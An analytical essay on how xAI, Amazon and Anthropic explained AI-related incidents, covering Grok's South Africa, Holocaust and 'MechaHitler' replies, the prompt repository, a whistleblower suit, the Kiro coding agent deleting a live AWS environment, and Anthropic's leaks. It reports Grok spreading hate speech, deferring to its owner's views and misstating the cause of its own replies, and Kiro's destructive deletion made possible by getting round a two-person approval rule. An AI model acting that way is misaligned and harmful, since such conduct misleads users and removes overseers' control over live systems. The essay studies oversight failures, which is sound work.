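Many of Grok's replies also disappeared from X, and The Decoder thought that X had deleted them systematically. xAI had acquired X in March, so one company controlled the chatbot, the logs and the site where the replies had appeared. The deletions made it harder for outsiders to establish when the replies had started and stopped, although users had saved plenty of screenshots. It is normal for a platform to remove false claims, but xAI did not mention the deletions in its statement.

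### How people received the statement

Few journalists thought the explanation settled the matter. PC Gamer called it basically the same excuse as last time. An article in the AI Incident Database described it as "eyebrow-raising" and noted that xAI had blamed its staff for a similar problem in February. But Bloomberg Law's headline was fairly neutral, reporting that xAI blamed "rogue tampering."

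Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, was more generous about the remedies than about the explanation. Newton called the publication of prompts a welcome step if the company stuck with it, and the monitoring team a rare investment by Musk in trust and safety, "assuming xAI actually follows through". Newton nevertheless saw no reason for anyone to trust Grok after that day. (The column discloses that Newton's boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor of xAI.)

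Researchers mostly commented before xAI had explained the incident, so they said little about its statement. Riedl said that nobody gives a chatbot an obsession like Golden Gate Claude's by accident, and that he would not put it past "certain individuals" to demand one. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus connected the episode to his February warning that Musk would use Grok to manipulate people's thinking. But in *Has Grok lost its mind and mind-melded with its owner?*, he conceded that the screenshot behind the warning, which Musk had posted, might have been fake. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* came after the statement and was milder. It concluded that developers need strict procedures for changing and testing their systems, and it welcomed the publication of the prompts.

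On Thursday, before xAI had posted anything, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, mocked the company by writing that he was sure it would "provide a full and transparent explanation soon" and then parodying Grok's replies. Altman was not a disinterested judge, since he was in a bitter legal dispute with Musk and his own company had withdrawn a flattering version of ChatGPT only weeks earlier. He was sharing a more serious post by Paul Graham, cofounder of the startup investor Y Combinator. Fortune (2025) reported that Graham thought the replies looked like the result of a recently applied patch and hoped they were not, because it would be "really bad" if those who controlled widely used AI systems editorialized through them on the fly. In its statement, xAI confirmed that there had been a recent patch but denied that the people in control had wanted it.

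### The suspicion that Musk was responsible

Many users assumed Musk had made or ordered the change. When xAI said the change was made at 3:15 a.m., they joked about how late he stays up.

Gizmodo set out the case in the most detail. The day before the replies drew attention, Musk had shared a post claiming that rows of white crosses in South Africa each stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it answered that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race, so Musk had a recent reason to be annoyed with Grok on this subject. He had also interfered with a product before, in 2023, when he flew back to Twitter's headquarters and demanded changes to its algorithm after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl drew more views than his own. The change to Grok's prompt was made at 3:15 a.m. in California, but Musk was traveling in the Middle East with Trump,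 and it was early afternoon in Qatar.

This establishes that Musk had a motive and a habit, and the time difference shows only that he may have been awake. None of it is evidence that he changed the prompt or told anyone to. Gizmodo guessed that he was behind the change but said it had no proof, and that employees might have seen Grok contradict their boss and tried to tilt it in his favor. That explanation fits the facts equally well, and the reporting did not uncover a message, log entry or witness that would show which one is right.

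Babuschkin had explicitly denied in February that Musk was involved. The May statement contained no such denial, and Musk had not commented by the time Platformer and PC Gamer published their articles. Little can be inferred from the omission, because companies leave things out of statements for many reasons, but it leaves the word "unauthorized" somewhat unclear. At most companies, an edit is unauthorized if nobody with the right to approve it has done so. If Musk, as the owner, could approve anything, then an edit he had ordered would be authorized in this sense, and the statement would be false. If xAI's review rule applied to him too, an edit he had ordered without review would still be unauthorized, and the statement would be literally true. xAI did not say whether anyone was exempt from the rule.

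### The Holocaust replies

On Thursday, May 15, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok answered six million, attributed the number to "mainstream sources", and said it was skeptical without primary evidence because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also condemned the genocide. There is a great deal of primary evidence, including Nazi Germany's own records, and the US State Department counts gross minimization of the number of victims as Holocaust denial.

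The next day another user asked Grok about its skepticism. Grok said an unauthorized change on May 14 had made it question mainstream narratives, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial*. In another reply, quoted by The Independent, it called the problem a "programming error" and blamed it on "a rogue employee's action". Grok now claimed to follow the historical consensus but still said that academics debated the exact figures.

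The chatbot gave this explanation, but several publications attributed it to xAI. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed the reply to the earlier change. The headline of Kassam (2025), *Musk's AI firm blames error for its Holocaust scepticism*, also credits the company with the explanation, although the article correctly attributes the words to Grok. TechCrunch, in *Grok says it’s ‘skeptical’ about Holocaust death toll, then blames ‘programming error’*, wrote more cautiously that Grok was "presumably" referring to the change xAI had already announced. According to The Decoder's update of May 19, xAI had not clarified whether the reply and the change were connected.

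A chatbot has no special access to the reasons for its earlier answers. Grok could search X, where xAI's statement was by then one of the most discussed posts about Grok, and it may have reused that excuse to answer a new question. Its confidence about the "rogue employee" is a reason for caution, since xAI had published no such detail.

The Decoder nevertheless thought the edit might have led to the Holocaust reply. The prompt text that Grok had shown Tufekci reportedly included a general instruction to be skeptical of mainstream narratives, which could have led Grok to express doubt about the Holocaust without anyone intending it. But nobody outside xAI has confirmed that the instruction existed. The timing also casts some doubt on this explanation, because Grok had stopped talking about South Africa within hours on Wednesday and the Holocaust reply came on Thursday. If xAI had fully restored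 the old prompt by then, the edit could not have caused the reply, and xAI had a second fault that its statement did not cover. The statement also left out the time of the reversal, which would help settle the question. The Decoder found that by May 21 Grok was answering questions about both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

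## Grok, July 2025 and after: whether the promised controls held

On July 8, 2025, less than eight weeks after xAI promised new checks on Grok's prompt, users of X noticed that the chatbot was praising Hitler. It called itself "MechaHitler" and made hostile remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted some of the posts, took the bot offline for a while, and apologized on July 12.

This time the company traced the posts to a software update and blamed no employee. It described the update in far more detail than it had the edit in May. The episode is also a test of the promises the company made in May.

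### An update that brought back old instructions

xAI released the update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. It changed "an upstream code path" for the X bot, which presumably means software that prepares the text the model reads before it replies. The update unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired but not deleted. The company disabled the bot after 16 hours, at about 3 p.m. on July 8.

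xAI ran ablations, the kind of removal test Anthropic later used on Claude Code, to find which lines had caused the harm. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces the three instructions that xAI singled out. One was to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another was to reflect the tone, context and language of the post Grok was answering, and the last was to write replies that sounded human and kept the conversation engaging.

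These lines could plausibly have produced what users saw. If a user tagged Grok under an antisemitic post, Grok might answer in the tone of the thread, and its answer would become part of the thread it read when the next person tagged it. xAI described a similar effect, in which Grok reinforced leanings that users had already brought out, including hate speech. The company also found that Grok sometimes ignored its core values to be engaging.

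xAI's July explanation was much more useful to outsiders than its May one, because it gave the wording of the instructions, how long they were active and how xAI investigated. xAI had blamed the May instruction on someone who broke its rules. The July instructions were apparently its own, since it described them as retired, which implies it had used them before, and its only excuse was that it hadn't meant to use them again.

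xAI also called the episode an isolated incident and blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. "Isolated" is hard to defend, because this was the third time in five months that a change to Grok's instructions had embarrassed the company. xAI also had a commercial reason to defend its models, since Musk launched a new one, Grok 4, the day after the posts drew attention.

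### Musk's explanations

On July 9, before xAI had published its findings, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and so had been open to manipulation, which put part of the responsibility on the users who provoked it. This partly agrees with xAI's later account, because a bot that copies the tone of a thread is easy to provoke. But xAI had told Grok to copy the tone, so some of the behavior Musk described as compliance with users resulted from the company's own instructions.

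On July 12, the day of the apology, Musk complained in a post that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing answers and "mechahitler". He said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and he blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the large trained model underneath the chatbot. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* reproduces the post.

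This is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that the model was not the cause. The retired lines may have triggered the posts, but a model trained on cleaner text might have followed the same lines without praising Hitler. In that case, deleting the lines would have removed the trigger but left the model's tendency to write such posts.

Musk's post also bears on whether xAI's review rule covered the owner, which the company left open in May. The post suggests that Musk was working on Grok's instructions himself, but it doesn't show that he could publish a line without anyone's approval. Still, if the owner drafts a line, the review depends on an employee being willing to reject it.

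### Whether anyone had reviewed the update

xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorized, and the press accounts of its statement contain nothing about who approved it. Neumann and colleagues write that xAI attributed the July hate speech to "unauthorized changes", but that was its explanation in May.

The update may have passed normal review because the reviewer didn't see what it would do. Reviewers usually look at the lines of code that have changed, so they could easily have missed the old instructions if those were in an existing file that the new code began to load. In that case, xAI would have kept its promise about review, but the review would not have prevented the problem.

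The promise may also have been too narrow. In May, xAI promised to stop employees from modifying "the prompt" without review. Read literally, that doesn't cover an engineer who edits the software that assembles the prompt, even though the edit changes the model's instructions. If xAI put its new check only on the prompt files, the July update could have bypassed it without anyone breaking a rule. Google's deployment check is broader because it covers both programs and their configuration.

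It's also possible that someone released the update without review and the new check either failed or did not yet exist, but no public evidence supports this. July is therefore weaker evidence of loose access than February or May, because companies that review their changes also release bad ones, as OpenAI and Anthropic have.

The July incident is better evidence about testing and monitoring. A few trial conversations in hostile threads would probably have exposed the fault before release. In May, xAI had promised a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. xAI said it observed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8" and began investigating immediately. If that means the morning in California, at least three hours passed between the discovery and the shutdown, and possibly many more. xAI did not say whether the monitoring team or the public noticed first. If the team was on duty overnight,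 it either missed the replies or lacked the authority to switch off the bot.

xAI's repairs were technical. It removed the deprecated code, restructured the whole system to prevent further abuse, and said it was publishing the new system prompt. Deleting dormant instructions is sensible because it keeps anyone from reviving them by accident, but it doesn't settle who must approve the next change to the software upstream of the bot.

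### What the published prompts revealed

The July episode was also the first serious test of xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, which keeps a dated history of every edit to the published files.

Neumann and colleagues collected several edits from the week after the posts. On July 9, xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from well-substantiated claims that were politically incorrect. On July 12, the day it apologized, it added a line giving Grok nearly the same permission. Three days later it removed a passage that told Grok it had a fantastic sense of dry humor, was "okay with vulgarity" and should never "parrot the crap from context".

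Anyone could see from the repository that xAI had withdrawn a permission after the scandal and restored a version of it three days later, which few companies would volunteer in a press release. The repository did not show who had asked for the edits.

Willison searched the repository's history for the instruction about offending people who are politically correct and found that it had never been there. This was the repository's most important failure, because for 16 hours Grok had been following text that the public had no way to read. A possible innocent explanation is that xAI retired the line before it opened the repository in May. Even so, outsiders learned of the mismatch only because xAI described it.

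The three lines that xAI identified as responsible did not include the permission to be politically incorrect. Someone relying only on the repository would probably have blamed that permission, because it was public, sounded relevant and disappeared the day after the scandal broke.

Willison concluded that xAI's manual process for publishing prompts was inadequate and recommended that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Automatic updates would prevent anyone from forgetting to publish a prompt or deciding not to, but they might not have revealed the July fault if the software added the old instructions after reading the prompt file. To cover that case, xAI would have to publish the final text that the model receives.

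Publishing the prompts worked better for a set of faults in Grok 4 that xAI announced on July 15. When users asked the new model for its surname, it searched the internet and found the MechaHitler meme. When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to agree with the company. xAI changed the prompts and pointed readers to the edits, and Willison could match each fault to its fix. xAI added an instruction that Grok reach its own analysis without relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later tightened that instruction.

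The opinion fault also complicates the suspicions about the earlier edits. According to xAI, Grok 4 had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. A chatbot can therefore lean toward its owner's views without any employee telling it to. This does not explain the February incident, when xAI confirmed that someone had added a line, but it is a reason not to assume that a hidden edit caused every slanted answer.

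The repository also lacked the prompts for Grok's personas, the characters that users can choose to talk to, judging by a list of its contents that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published in November 2025. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the institute's regular assessment, lists the prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, along with text that xAI adds for outside developers. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's own website had exposed some of the persona prompts, including those for a romantic anime character, a therapist, and a persona meant to convince users that conspiracy theories are true.

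### The repository after November 2025

In the same assessment, the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. That description soon went out of date. The company now uses the name SpaceXAI on GitHub, and a copy of its page saved in September 2026 shows that the prompt repository was last updated on November 18, 2025, almost ten months earlier.

The company had updated seven of its nine public GitHub repositories during 2026, including those for its coding agent and the algorithm that selects posts on X. It had not updated the prompt repository or the one for a Grok model it released in 2024. The prompt repository had 66 open issues, which are questions and complaints from users, and 27 proposed edits waiting for a decision.

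The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index* dates the last update to December 2025, but GitHub's own date is probably more reliable. The institute still described the releases as regular, which was too favorable by then.

xAI probably did not stop changing its prompts, since it had rewritten them several times in one week the previous July. The gap also includes early January 2026, when users were asking Grok for sexually suggestive or nudifying images nearly 6,700 times an hour, according to Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*. This later failure did not depend on a revived instruction. If xAI changed Grok's instructions in response, it did not publish the edit in the repository.

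xAI kept its repository of system prompts up to date for about six months, although this was the promise outsiders could check most easily. Even an outdated repository is more than most companies offer. Of the nine developers in the 2026 index, only Anthropic and xAI had disclosed any system prompts for their deployed models.

### Outside assessments of xAI's governance

xAI's promise of "additional checks and measures" on prompt edits is much harder to verify because the company did not explain what they were. The closest substitute for an explanation is the company's written statements about who makes safety decisions.

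*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the documents in which twelve companies, including xAI, describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from AI. It uses 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

One group of criteria covered risk governance, including who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the results. The median score on these criteria was 20%. A company that matched its best competitor on each one would have scored 75%, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores.

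The study also looked for an executive whose job is to oversee risk. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The study does not credit xAI with such a post. Stelling and colleagues also found that the frameworks left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. An employee at xAI can apparently change a chatbot's politics overnight, so it would help to know which executive is accountable for such changes.

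This evidence is indirect because Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and they acknowledge that practice may differ. A company could enforce strict review of every prompt without mentioning it in a framework about bioweapons and cyberattacks. xAI also revised its framework on December 30 (xAI, 2025), so the scores may apply to an older version.

The revised framework has some legal force. xAI presents it as complying with a California law on frontier AI, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The penalty applies only to what a company puts in its framework, and xAI made its May promises about prompt review in a post on X.

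In the 2026 index, a panel of seven experts gave xAI an F overall, down from a D the previous winter. The panel also gave it an F for governance and accountability, a grade the Future of Life Institute defines as having no credible accountability framework, and a D for its safety framework. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure connecting a breach of the company's risk thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

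These grades partly reflect how much xAI disclosed, since it did not return the institute's survey and the panel had to rely on public material. The governance grade was also based on the company's legal structure and whistleblower protections, so it does not establish who can edit a prompt. Whistleblower protections still matter to change control, because an employee who sees colleagues skipping a check may be the only person able to report it before the public sees the result.

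### Kim v. xAI and SpaceX

On June 9, 2026, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued the company in a California state court, along with SpaceX, which had acquired it in February. *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), the complaint from his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. No court is known to have tested his allegations.

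Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. From December 2024 he led a team that built research tools and reported to Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder. He says he complained repeatedly that xAI spent too little on safety and that Grok might help people build weapons. In June 2025 he began studying Grok's political and racial bias with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, and in August he sent a report to the legal department. Ba fired him on September 15, the week Kim was due to present the work to the company's leaders.

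Kim disputes what he calls xAI's "bad code" explanation for the MechaHitler posts. He alleges that the posts came from clumsy instructions meant to counteract a possible bias in the Grok 4 models. He says Musk wanted models that rejected anything Musk considered "woke", and that xAI should have fixed the bias through better training instead of changing Grok's instructions.

Both sides attribute the posts to instructions and disagree mainly over whether anyone meant Grok to follow them that night. If Kim is right, the update was a deliberate attempt to shift Grok's answers, and it went wrong. Calling the instructions "deprecated" would then have been misleading. The release log and the history of the unpublished files could probably show which side is right.

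However, Kim offers little support for this part of the case. He does not identify who wrote the instructions or released the update, and he moved to the safety team full-time only after the posts. The bias he was studying, in which Grok favored some racial groups over others, also differs from copying the tone of an extremist thread. His warnings may have been justified even if they did not predict this failure.

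### One manager to blame

Kim's complaint itself puts most of the responsibility on one person, Ba. Kim says Ba told him that "AI safety is useless" and that AI would kill everyone anyway. He alleges that Ba resisted safeguards for Grok 4 and later misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests required in Europe, until Musk intervened. Kim describes Musk as an owner who expected proper safety testing and whose directives Ba ignored.

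As with the employee whom xAI blamed in February, one question is who gave Ba so much power. According to Kim, Musk told him on September 12 that Ba could not name a single rubric the company used to evaluate its models. Three days later, Ba still had the authority to fire Kim, who was studying the problem. Kim says he wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back and got no reply. Even if every detail is true, the account would not clear the company's leadership, because Musk had learned of serious failings and left Ba in charge.

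Kim had practical reasons to present the case this way. He is suing the two companies, not Ba, and evidence of a hostile supervisor helps him argue that the firing was retaliation. Ba was also convenient to blame by then, since The American Bazaar describes him as a former cofounder. Kim also has a financial interest, because he claims xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting.

One of Kim's allegations fits outside evidence. He says most of xAI's safety team left after he was fired, and the Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team. The institute stopped collecting evidence six days before Kim sued, so its finding did not come from his complaint.

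Kim filed three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public, and a week after the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced him as its president. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Neither company is known to have answered the allegations publicly since.

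## Amazon and Anthropic, 2025–2026: user error and human error

xAI had to explain what its chatbot told the public. Amazon and Anthropic had to explain failures in how they ran their own software, and both companies pointed to a human mistake. Amazon did so mainly to show that its AI tool was not to blame. Anthropic's first statement was similar, but within a week the engineer who created its coding tool was writing that such failures are never one person's fault.

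### The 13-hour interruption

Kiro is a coding agent that can change software by itself as well as suggest changes. Amazon launched it in July 2025 and both uses and sells it. In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division, let Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", the live setup in which the system ran. The resulting interruption lasted 13 hours.

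The Financial Times published this account in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's report, which also described a second incident involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". If that is right, someone at AWS could have fixed the weakness beforehand. But the employee was anonymous, and the report gives no example of a warning that managers ignored.

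AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders therefore have to compare what unnamed employees told a newspaper with what the company chose to publish.

### Amazon's rebuttal

Amazon replied on February 20 with a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", not AI. The company also told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

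Much of the post was about how small the disruption was. It affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Corey Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, objected to the figure of one region in 39. AWS runs its mainland China regions separately from the rest, and Quinn (2026) wrote in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Cost Explorer had gone down for all of them. AWS told The Decoder that the interruption affected one of its two regions there. The outage was minor on either account, and Amazon was entitled to point that out.

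In its post, Amazon called the interruption "brief" but did not dispute that it had lasted 13 hours or that Kiro had deleted the environment. Flyingpenguin's blog post *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage* argues that Amazon's correction therefore confirmed the core of the story. GeekWire noted that the newspaper's original article had already included Amazon's main defense.

Amazon and the newspaper disagreed about the second incident. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The newspaper may well have named the wrong division, but Amazon did not deny that there had been a second event, which matters more for judging how the company supervises its agents.

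### How an agent gets past a two-person rule

A request to change something on a cloud platform comes with credentials that identify a role, and the platform checks whether that role is allowed to make the change. It does not normally check who or what wrote the request. If an engineer starts an agent with their own credentials, the platform treats a deletion the agent generates the same as one the engineer typed.

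According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them. Changes like these normally needed a second person's approval, but in both incidents the engineers could make them without it, so their agents could too. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* describes the usual rule slightly differently, as requiring two people to approve Kiro's changes, but the exemption worked the same way.

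A two-person rule is supposed to ensure that no change depends on one person's judgment. When an engineer is exempt from the rule, only one person considers the change. If that engineer hands the task to an agent and does not supervise it, the change can go through without anyone considering it.

Amazon responded that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it takes any action. This brings one person back into the process, as long as the engineer leaves the default on and reads what they are approving. But users can configure which actions Kiro takes, and Amazon did not say how the engineer in December had set it up. "User error" could mean that the engineer made an ordinary mistake by reading and approving a request to delete a live environment, or that they had let Kiro run unattended and may never have seen the request.

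Companies can close this gap in at least two ways. They can give the agent its own role with narrower permissions than its operator's, or they can set the platform to require a second approval for dangerous changes, no matter whose credentials are used. Google's deployment check takes the second approach.

The incident also differs from the kind of unauthorized change xAI reported in May 2025, because the role's permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment. A log of rule violations might therefore not have recorded the deletion. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", and Amazon may not have intended Kiro to be able to delete the environment.

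### Which user made the error

Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", as quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Taken literally, this makes it doubtful that the engineer running Kiro was the user who erred, because engineers at large companies do not usually set their own permissions. If somebody else configured the role, the engineer was using access the company had granted, and the mistake Amazon identified was made by whoever configured the role and whoever should have checked it.

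The word "expected" also implies that someone at AWS believed the role had narrower permissions than it did. Routinely checking each role's permissions against what its holders needed might have revealed the discrepancy before December. Amazon did not say whether it ran such checks, or how many other engineers had overly broad permissions.

### What the remedy implies

After the outage, AWS trained staff and introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. The Decoder wrote that adding these measures only after the incidents fit poorly with the claim of simple user error.

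The objection is a good one, because training addresses a user's mistake, while mandatory review restricts every engineer, including those who have never made one. Amazon's decision to make review mandatory also implies that the route Kiro took had not required it. This is consistent with the Financial Times account, in which a second approval was normal practice but some engineers could work without it. The remedy therefore fits "misconfigured access controls" much better than "user error", although Amazon presented the two as the same thing.

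Amazon could reply that improving its controls after an accident does not amount to admitting negligence. It wrote that it added the safeguards because it insists on learning from its operations, even when the impact is small. That policy is reasonable, and critics who treat every fix as an admission give companies a reason to keep their fixes quiet. Still, the safeguards show which control was missing in December, whether or not it was reasonable for AWS to lack it.

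The scope of the new rule is less clear. "Peer review for production access" could mean that a colleague must approve each change to a live system, or that a colleague must approve an engineer's request for access. In the second case, the engineer, or an agent with the same credentials, could then make any number of changes alone. Only the first requirement would reliably have made a second person approve the deletion before Kiro carried it out.

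Quinn pointed out that reviews need people to do them, and Amazon had been laying people off. The company cut roughly 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Many of the first group were middle managers, and it is not known how many of those who left would have reviewed engineers' work. But a review rule adds little protection if reviewers are so rushed that they approve everything.

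### Whether any tool could have done it

Amazon's best argument is that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action", and this is true. A badly written script or a tired engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment. Banning Kiro without changing the role's permissions would have left most of the danger in place. Serious failures also happen without AI agents. AWS had a far more serious outage in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and disrupted services such as Snapchat and Venmo, and which it blamed on a bug in its automation software.

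Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error, but replied that in this case a person hadn't. The permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, but Kiro's choice of solution also helps explain why the deletion happened. An engineer asked to fix a fault in a live service would probably hesitate before deleting it, and a company that gives someone broad permissions partly relies on that hesitation. When an agent inherits the permissions, the company relies on the agent's judgment instead, usually without having separately decided to trust it.

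Agents that are no more error-prone than people can still cause more accidents, because they can work much faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers and agents each make one destructive mistake in every 10,000 changes. An engineer who makes 50 changes a week will make one about every four years, while an agent that makes 1,000 a week will make one about every ten weeks. Amazon could therefore be right that mistakes are no more common with AI tools, if it is counting mistakes per change, and still have far more accidents unless it tightens permissions as the number of changes grows.

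Amazon's claim of coincidence is harder to assess. Its leaders had set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If most engineers use such tools, the tools will be involved in many incidents they did not cause, which supports Amazon's claim. But it is odd to treat an engineer's use of Kiro as a personal choice that happened to go wrong when the company had asked its engineers to use AI more.

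Amazon also had a commercial reason to defend the tool. GeekWire noted that AWS sells agents to its customers, so a story about one of them deleting a live system was particularly unwelcome. Quinn wrote that AWS normally responds to an outage with a terse notice or an excellent technical summary, and that he could not recall it ever publicly demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine disruption. He concluded that Amazon had sacrificed its engineers' reputations to protect a product. That is somewhat exaggerated, since Amazon identified no one, but its unusual response is evidence that it was most concerned with protecting the product.

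### The shopping site in March 2026

Amazon had more failures in early March, when its retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. One of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. Fortune (2026), drawing on CNBC and the Financial Times, reported that an internal document prepared for a meeting about the incidents cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

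Amazon published a second correction on March 11. It said only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that none had involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error and described the cause as "unrelated to AI".

This is a strange description of a case in which an AI tool gave the bad advice. An engineer who read the wiki directly might also have been misled, as Amazon could fairly say, but might have noticed how old the page was. Its age is easier to miss when a tool presents the contents as an answer. The failure had at least three causes: nobody had updated the wiki, the tool relied on it, and the engineer trusted the tool. Calling the failure user error singles out the last.

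The denial was also narrower than the deleted sentence. A change that an engineer made on an AI tool's advice would fall under "AI-assisted changes" but not "AI-written code." According to Roytburg, the document described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's correction dealt with a few outages in a single week. Both accounts could be accurate. The two versions of the document do not show whether the sentence was deleted to hide an embarrassing finding or because someone decided that the draft overstated the role of AI.

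Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, was more open with his staff, acknowledging that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. He announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the temporary measures covered roughly 335 systems for 90 days. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The denial could be literally true if the extra steps applied to every change, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

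In its March correction, unlike the February one, Amazon conceded that its own systems had let an engineering team's mistake do more damage than they should have. This comes close to the system approach, but Amazon made the admission in a sentence meant mainly to clear AI of blame, and the only remedies it mentioned in the post were that it had "addressed the issue" and updated its internal guidance.

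### Anthropic's unpublished files

On March 26, 2026, Fortune magazine reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog were open to anyone who knew how to request them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*). Many were discarded images and logos. Others described a private retreat for chief executives and a model called Mythos, which the company considered its most capable yet. Anthropic fixed the problem after Fortune told the company about it.

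The files were in a content management system, the software a company uses to store and publish material for its website. Everything staff uploaded was public unless somebody marked it as private, so forgetting the setting could expose a confidential file. If uploads had been private by default, forgetting it would have left a picture missing from a web page, and somebody would soon have noticed.

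Anthropic attributed the exposure to "human error in the CMS configuration", and the spokesperson added that it was "unrelated to Claude, Cowork, or any Anthropic AI tools". Reporters were bound to ask whether those tools were involved, because Anthropic had boasted of automating much of its software development with its own agents. The company's answer may well be correct, but Amazon explained the Kiro outage in the same way, saying that someone had misconfigured access and that its AI product was not responsible.

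Anthropic did not explain who had configured the system, how long the files had been exposed or whether anyone had checked the settings. In iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, an outside developer tried to reconstruct the technical details, which the company had not published, from an archived copy of the leaked draft.

### The source code of Claude Code

Five days later, Anthropic released a routine update of Claude Code that exposed the tool's source code. The update included a file meant for internal debugging. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), this file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, soon found it, and within hours others had copied the code across GitHub.

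Anthropic called the source code leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said no sensitive customer data was involved. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reports that Anthropic denied anyone had bypassed them.

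The denial protects the employee more than the company. Anthropic could have said that one person ignored a working safeguard if somebody had skipped a check, but if nobody skipped one, the source code went out with the normal safeguards in place. Paz compared the checks at large companies to a vault that needs several keys, and said that at Anthropic a single wrong setting or click seemed to have been enough to release the code.

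Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave a fuller explanation on X that night. He wrote that releasing the tool involved a few manual steps and that "we didn't do one of the steps correctly". The "we" may have been deliberate, and it was consistent with his other posts. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* quotes one in which he wrote that "it's never an individual's fault - it's the process, the culture, or the infra", meaning infrastructure. Blameless reviews follow the same principle. xAI's Babuschkin had taken nearly the opposite approach when he discussed a new colleague on X a year earlier.

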